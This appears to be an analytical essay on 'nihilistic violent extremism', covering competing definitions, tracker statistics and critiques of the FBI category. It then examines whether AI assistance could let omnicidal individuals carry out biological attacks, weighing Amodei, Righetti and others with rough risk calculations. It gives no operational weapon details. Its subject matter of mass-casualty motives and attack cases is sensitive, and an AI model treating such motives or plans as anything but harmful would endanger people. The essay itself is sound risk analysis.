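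PERIL's *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) is the better source on violence itself. It counts 210 plots and attacks worldwide from 2014 to mid-November 2026, with 228 people killed. The United States had 16 in 2026, compared with 15 in the whole of 2025, so American plots and attacks hardly increased in a year when the FBI reported an 85 per cent rise in cases. Elsewhere, plots and attacks more than doubled, from 21 to 53. The FBI could credit its investigations for the difference, and it may have a point, since police stopped 60 per cent of the American plots before anyone carried them out, compared with 41 per cent abroad. Either way, the FBI's 1,474 cases are not a count of people planning to kill.

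### Four families of definition

There is little agreement on which cases count as NVE. PERIL's *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE* sorts existing definitions into four families according to how they treat ideology. Clifford takes the dismissive view that NVE is not a distinct phenomenon and that the people concerned are either ideological extremists or criminals. Restrictive definitions include only cases with no ideology at all. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), for example, describes NVE as violent acts that lack an ideological motive and come from a misanthropic worldview. Conditional definitions, such as Europol's, allow some ideology if it is incoherent, or if the attacker uses it as decoration or as an excuse. Inclusive definitions cover anyone who seeks the collapse of society, whatever the cause, and PERIL places the FBI's definition in this family.

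Whether Casap belongs in the category depends on the definition. He would count under an inclusive definition but not under a restrictive one. Under a conditional definition, the answer would depend on how seriously an analyst took his talk of race.

PERIL places its definition between the conditional and the inclusive ones. It holds that NVE offenders seek personal meaning, gratification and notoriety, and act whether or not they expect to change anything. To be included in PERIL's tracker, a database of incidents, an event must have led to criminal charges or a court-approved risk protection order, or have been an attack or attempted attack that the perpetrator did not survive. Online talk alone is not enough. The case must also have at least one of three features: a link to a known NVE group, inspiration from earlier NVE attackers, or professed views marked by misanthropy, a belief that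 society is beyond repair, and personal or social aims instead of political ones.

One feature is enough to qualify, so a 764 blackmailer who has never expressed an opinion about society still counts. This rule is sensible for tracking a network, but it means readers can't infer motives from the total. In August 2026, PERIL had analysed 214 incidents, with 67 deaths. Its total was 389 incidents on 6 November and 395, with 232 deaths, by mid-November. Most of the increase probably comes from researchers adding older and foreign cases, since the violence itself is unlikely to have grown that much in twelve weeks.

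### Does the category describe anyone?

Clifford, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, calls "nihilistic violent extremism" an oxymoron. Extremists by definition use violence for a political or social goal, and having a goal means thinking something is worth achieving, which a nihilist denies. This objection to the name is fair but not very damaging, because the FBI could keep the category and rename it.

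Clifford's stronger objection is that the main groups in the category fail its definition for opposite reasons. In his view, 764 doesn't meet the clause about goals, since its members mainly want status, sexual gratification and violence for its own sake. No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult do have goals, but they are neo-Nazi goals. Both groups want society to collapse because they expect white supremacy to do well afterwards. No Lives Matter even broke publicly with 764 in 2024, partly because 764 had strayed from neo-Nazi doctrine. If Clifford is right, the groups share only a set of chatrooms.

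Marc-André Argentino, a researcher on extremism, thinks some people do fit the category. *Nihilistic Violent Extremism (NVE)* describes their motive as "anti-telic", meaning that they want social order to collapse as an end in itself and have no plan for what should replace it. This idea is clearer than the FBI's because it separates people who want only collapse from those who want to build something afterwards. It would also exclude Casap. However, it is hard to show that many of the people under investigation have this motive, because much of the evidence is chat messages from a culture that, by Argentino's own account, relies on irony and shock humour.

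*A Terrorism of Vengeance* (Ware, 2025) defends the category on more practical grounds. Police and intelligence agencies have struggled for years with attackers who borrow from several ideologies or none, and in 2021 the then FBI director, Christopher Wray, spoke of cases that were "more about the violence than the ideology". A shared term lets offices in different places compare such cases. Ware also argues that it helps people recognise school shootings, which they used to dismiss as meaningless, as something organised. He finds the same isolation and suicidal intent among school shooters, violent incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners) and NVEs, and suggests that suicide prevention might work against all three.

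Hughes adds that the US government would not pursue 764 hard enough without treating it as terrorism. Clifford persuasively replies that people who crave notoriety enjoy being called terrorists, and he has seen members of these networks boast that the authorities now rank them with the Islamic State. More resources for protecting children would not have that effect, although Washington may provide the money only if the problem is called terrorism.

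### Klippenstein's objection

The journalist Ken Klippenstein, who first reported the term in April 2025, thinks its purpose is political. In *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, he calls it a euphemism that lets the Trump administration shift attention away from right-wing and white nationalist violence while sounding neutral. He reports that its use has spread to the Army, the State Department and local police.

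Ware considers the charge overstated because the problem is older than the administration. NCITE found more than two dozen arrests from earlier years that fit the category. Raia still listed racially motivated extremism among the main domestic threats in November 2026, so NVE has not replaced it. But Ware concedes that officials could use the term to hide white supremacy, and some cases lend support to that concern. When the Justice Department announced the arrest of two alleged 764 leaders in April 2025, it mentioned the network's wish to bring down the government but left out its neo-Nazi leanings. After two gunmen attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, CBS News described them as NVEs. Clifford points out that their purported 75-page manifesto identifies both as neo-Nazis and mentions nihilism only once, as something to fight.

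This evidence shows that the category can include cases that have a plainer name. It doesn't prove that anyone designed the category as a diversion, and its use mostly against people who abuse children suggests that no one did.

Klippenstein also worries that such labels turn people who are merely gloomy into suspects. In *New “Terrorist” Threat*, Boguslaw and Klippenstein (2026) published a report on "Eco-Nihilist/Anti-Human Extremism". The report came from the Minnesota Fusion Center, a state office that shares intelligence among police forces, not from the FBI. The center describes a movement that combines extreme environmentalism with the view that humanity harms the planet, but admits that no cohesive movement exists.

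Its only example is Bartkus, who is a poor one because he wanted the rest of nature gone along with humans. An extreme environmentalist might want humans gone so that the rest of nature can flourish.

### Livelsberger and Bartkus under the definition

Officials do not appear to have formally applied the NVE label to either bomber. The closest they came was the FBI's remark about Bartkus's "nihilistic ideations".

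Livelsberger had political aims, but he does not meet the FBI definition's clause about collapse, because he feared collapse. PERIL's rules would also exclude him, since he had no link to an NVE group or its heroes.

Ware calls the Palm Springs bombing perhaps the purest "nihilistic" attack so far, which is understandable in the loose sense of the word. The attack fits the FBI's definition less well. Bartkus had a goal that could pass as social or even religious, but it did not come mainly from hatred of society. He objected to the suffering of living creatures, most of which have never belonged to a society. He also did not choose his target indiscriminately. He would qualify more easily for PERIL's tracker because he admired the Sandy Hook gunman, whom 17 of the plotters and attackers it lists also cite. That admiration would qualify him regardless of his wish to end all life.

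### Collapse and the death of everyone

Some official documents do not clearly distinguish hating society from wanting humanity dead. For example, an Army warning that Klippenstein obtained defines the NVE motive as "hatred of humanity or society". Argentino reports that NVE writings celebrate extinction, call mankind a "cancer" and urge readers to "erase the species".

If governments fell and cities emptied but a billion people survived, someone who wanted society to collapse would have succeeded, but someone who wanted everyone dead would not. Many of the aims in this category require survivors. Neo-Nazi accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse, expect white people to live through it. A 764 member who trades recordings needs other members' admiration, and a school shooter who hopes to outdo Columbine needs fans to remember the attack.

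Somebody who wants only collapse could still endanger everyone, because he might use a weapon he could not control and care little how far the harm spread. He would be reckless about human extinction rather than seeking it. The networks may also include a few people who mean the talk of erasing the species literally. The FBI's case count cannot show how many, because it can include suspects who never wanted human extinction.

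## Whether the cases show that people want to kill everyone

People who worry about AI and biological weapons fear someone with Bartkus's aim and a chatbot's help, but with a virus in place of the bomb. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass death.
2. Most of them lack the skill to do it.
3. AI could supply the skill.
4. Some of them would then choose a pathogen (a virus or other organism that causes disease) and keep at it until they succeeded.

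If all four are true, AI help with biological weapons will probably kill a great many people eventually. The attacker would not have to want everyone dead, since wanting a million deaths would be enough. The desire to kill everyone matters for the further claim that someone would try to end the human species.

### Some people want mass death

The philosopher Émile Torres has written for a decade about who might want to destroy the world. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to set off an apocalyptic war. Its leader expected to emerge from the war as a new Christ, so he expected other people to survive it.

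Few people have reason to want human extinction. In an earlier paper, *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres points out that anyone who seeks it has to be suicidal as well as omnicidal, which rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. Torres thinks the two Columbine killers would have pressed a "doomsday button" if they had had one. This guess is doubtful because, by Torres's own account, they wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing, and extinction would have left nobody to see it.

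In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) make the simplest argument for the premise: there are about eight billion people, many of whom suffer from mental illness or trauma, so it is "almost certain that at least a handful" will decide that humanity should die. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how many of them would ever act on it.

Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured by how hard it would be to destroy humanity. One person would find it much harder than a group would, and most members of a group would have to want the same thing. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for thrills, but those are poor reasons to help end the world. That leaves ideology, and Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could plausibly provide the motive.

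One motive for killing everyone is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, called cathartic utopianism. Aum Shinrikyo held a version of it. Another is extreme environmentalism, though some of its followers would settle for destroying civilisation. Many people drawn to these ideas still want someone to survive. RISE, a small American group of the 1970s, planned to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with its own members.

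The remaining candidate is strong negative utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness and suffering they produce. Negative utilitarians put reducing suffering first, and in the strong version nothing else counts. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, under this theory, someone who could kill everybody painlessly ought to do it, because the dead do not suffer. Smart called this person the "benevolent world-exploder" and meant the example as an objection. A sincere believer who accepted the consequence would want nobody to survive.

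In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any non-state actor explicitly adopt this view as a platform. They judged the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or the collapse of civilisation "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term".

### Whether Bartkus changes that finding

The 2023 finding is out of date, because Bartkus comes closer to Smart's world-exploder than any group Kallenborn and Ackerman describe. In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, an essay written for Truthdig the month after the bombing, Torres traces efilism to negative utilitarianism and describes efilists as people who would press a "big red button" to erase the world. If Torres is right about efilism's origins, Bartkus adopted a view closely related to strong negative utilitarianism as his platform and bombed a building for it.

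It is slightly out of date, though. Bartkus's complaint about consent doesn't fit strict negative utilitarianism, under which consent matters only where it affects suffering, and neither does his anger at his own existence. A bomb that injures four people without killing them also adds to suffering, which a negative utilitarian would have to justify by some later gain.

The car bombing behind a clinic does not change the verdict of extremely low risk, because that verdict rested mainly on how hard it is to kill everyone. It does weaken the reassurance that such groups are unlikely to form, since Bartkus and Park found each other even though their beliefs were very rare. A chatbot could also do some of the work of an accomplice, which would make a group less necessary. Kallenborn and Ackerman include AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

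*Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's shorter version of the paper, had also advised security agencies to watch for groups with negative utilitarian motives, but the FBI had never heard of Bartkus.

Torres guesses that efilism has a few hundred adherents. The movement's Reddit forum was far larger, but people can join a forum without sharing its beliefs. Either way, almost no one who thinks that life should end has tried to kill other people. Some organised supporters of extinction, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, only ask people to stop having children. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) cites that movement in a scenario where the wish to kill everyone spreads. The scenario includes other motives, such as revenge for humanity's crimes and the feeling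 of absolute power, but it is fiction and so is not evidence that anyone has these motives now.

### Most of them lack the skill

Dario Amodei, the head and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known statement of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career, and such a person rarely wants to kill strangers. The disturbed loner who does want to kill them lacks the training. Amodei fears that AI would break this correlation by giving the loner a specialist's abilities.

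Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, so he may benefit if people think it is powerful. He also sees test results that outsiders do not. Acting on his warnings costs his company money, since he reports that the filters Anthropic uses against biological misuse account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. But this premise is about murderers, and running an AI company gives him no special insight into them.

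One objection to the idea that skilled people are less likely to want to carry out attacks is that terrorists are "often well educated", as the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) notes. Amodei replies that if an attack requires a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if skilled people are less likely to want to try. The reply is sound, but it leaves the correlation without much direct support. As evidence, Amodei offers school shootings, which take little skill and which unskilled people do commit. However, wanting to kill one's classmates is quite different from wanting to kill a million strangers.

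Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, assumes the opposite correlation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Righetti estimates how many people per million in each group would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon: 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for people with a first degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 for everyone else. Biologists are more aware that the option exists, and their better chance of success makes trying more tempting. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, was an anthrax researcher.

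Amodei and Righetti may both be right, because Amodei is talking about who wants to kill and Righetti about who would start work on a virus. People rarely start a long project that they expect to fail. If AI made success look more likely, more unskilled people would start, so Righetti doubles the rate for the two less qualified groups in a scenario with very capable AI.

The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), and almost none of them have attacked anyone. So the motive is very rare among people with the skill. That fits Amodei's view, but it would also be true if the motive were very rare among everyone.

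### AI could supply it

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and concluded that the models of that time posed no immediate risk. The evidence from mid-2025 conflicts. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. But when the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks, only 5 to 7 per cent finished the core ones, whether or not they had a chatbot. Transformer reports that many of them found YouTube more useful. The results may differ because a model can be good at planning and still be little help to someone who lacks manual skill. AI has improved a great deal since then, so neither result is a good guide to the present.

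Industry leaders mostly share Amodei's concern. In June 2026 he and senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter about AI-derived biological weapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, is probably the critic closest to them in standing. Writing in Time, Hersman and Nelson (2026) do not dismiss the danger, but they object that the field is "overly focused" on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*) and think states and organised groups get too little attention. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If they are right, AI matters most for people who already have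 much of the skill, and the number of angry amateurs matters less than Amodei suggests.

### Some would choose a pathogen and persist

Abi Olvera, who interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, writes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that biological weapons are rare partly because "they're bad weapons". An attacker cannot aim a virus, control when it spreads or easily protect his own side. Someone who wants to do harm will usually do better with a bomb or a gun, and AI makes bombings easier to plan too. So even if AI makes biological weapons easier to produce, they may not become more attractive than the alternatives.

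This objection is strong for ordinary terrorists. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. The objection is much weaker for someone with an omnicidal motive, who has no side to protect and doesn't need to control who dies. However, Bartkus wanted everything dead and still built a bomb rather than a weapon that spreads.

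Amodei writes that "the best objection" is that people who might want to carry out such an attack may not do so, even if AI makes it possible. A disease might infect the attacker and would not appeal to someone with military fantasies. The work could also take months, which may require more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei adds that types of killing go in and out of fashion. Serial murder was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the change.

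But he considers this "very flimsy protection to rely on". He argues that motives can change without warning and that some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk if many people have the means over several years.

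The hijackers are only a partial answer, because although they were patient, they belonged to an organisation with a cause and a people to preserve. The argument depends on there being someone equally patient who does not care whom he kills. As for sudden changes of fashion, Covid-19 showed the whole world what a virus can do, but Righetti reports that it did not seem to make biological weapons more salient to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. Loners may be more impressionable than these groups. Amodei's remark about fashions also supports both sides, because one successful attack could start a fashion.

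His point that it only has to happen once is harder to answer, because one patient killer would be enough even if the typical killer is impatient. But the point doesn't help estimate how long it would be before that happened.

Righetti estimates that, of those willing to spend a month on such a weapon, about 32 per cent would continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. These figures are rough, and his range for a year runs from 2 to 30 per cent. The Palm Springs bombing is worrying because, if prosecutors were right, Park started buying chemicals two and a half years beforehand. Buying and storing chemicals is easier than persisting through months of failed laboratory work, but the case shows that people in this milieu can stick to a plan.

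### Kaufman's claim about small attacks

Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of engineered pandemics, thinks the record of past attacks undercounts the people who would kill everyone if they could. Some people believe the world would be better without humans, for the sake of animals or to end suffering. Kaufman thinks they would not carry out a small attack, because it would cause misery without bringing extinction closer. They would act only when they had a decent chance of killing everyone. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) similarly argues that a negative utilitarian would prefer a weapon likely to kill everyone to one that leaves more people suffering.

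Kaufman's attacker, unlike Amodei's disturbed loner, is capable, careful and convinced that he is doing right, and he might work in secret for years. Such a person already has the patience that is lacking according to Amodei's objection.

Bartkus carried out one small attack, which Kaufman says people who want to kill everyone would avoid. Kaufman could reply that Bartkus wanted publicity and his own death, and that more calculating people are still waiting. One bomber's case cannot refute that. The philosopher Simon Knutsson similarly points out that a list of people who had voiced omnicidal urges leaves out anyone who had them and kept quiet.

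But if some people with this aim do commit small attacks, the record of small attacks is evidence of how many such people there are. The FBI had seen no antinatalist violence before Bartkus. The larger the share of these people who would act early, as he did, the more strongly that absence suggests there are few of them. Kaufman's claim is still reasonable for the most disciplined believers, though nobody has shown that any exist.

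### Illustration 1: one person in ten million

Suppose that one person in ten million wants mass death badly enough to consider a biological attack. With a world population of eight billion, that makes 800 people. If 1 per cent of them try in a given year, there are 8 attempts, and if 1 per cent of those succeed, the result is

800 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.08 attacks a year,

or about one every twelve and a half years. All three inputs are guesses, and each moves the result in proportion. If the motive is ten times rarer, the wait becomes 125 years. If AI raises the chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent, the result is 0.8 attacks a year.

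Published risk models have the same form. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm done, but for biological attacks it gives no figure for the number of attempts. Righetti gives a figure for every term. He puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths at 0.15 per cent without advanced AI help, and at about 1 per cent (range 0.15 to 13 per cent) with very capable AI and no new precautions. The median estimates of eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work were somewhat lower, at 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

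Much of that uncertainty is about motive. Righetti's range for biologists with doctorates is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year, a hundredfold difference. Better laboratory trials would not narrow this range, because they measure what people can do with AI, not how many want to do it.

### Illustration 2: no biological plot among twelve

The ICCT analysed twelve plots in which attackers used generative AI. Even if none of them involved a biological weapon, twelve cases are too few to show that people who plot with AI are not interested in such weapons.

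If the true share of biological plots were *p*, the chance of finding none in a random sample of twelve would be (1 − *p*)¹². That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.22, so finding none is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of up to about 22 per cent.

Even this assumes that the twelve cases are a random sample, which they are not. A careful plotter who worked alone on a virus would be less likely to appear among them than a teenager who told a chatbot about a knife. A random sample would need to contain about 3,000 plots, none of them biological, to bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand.
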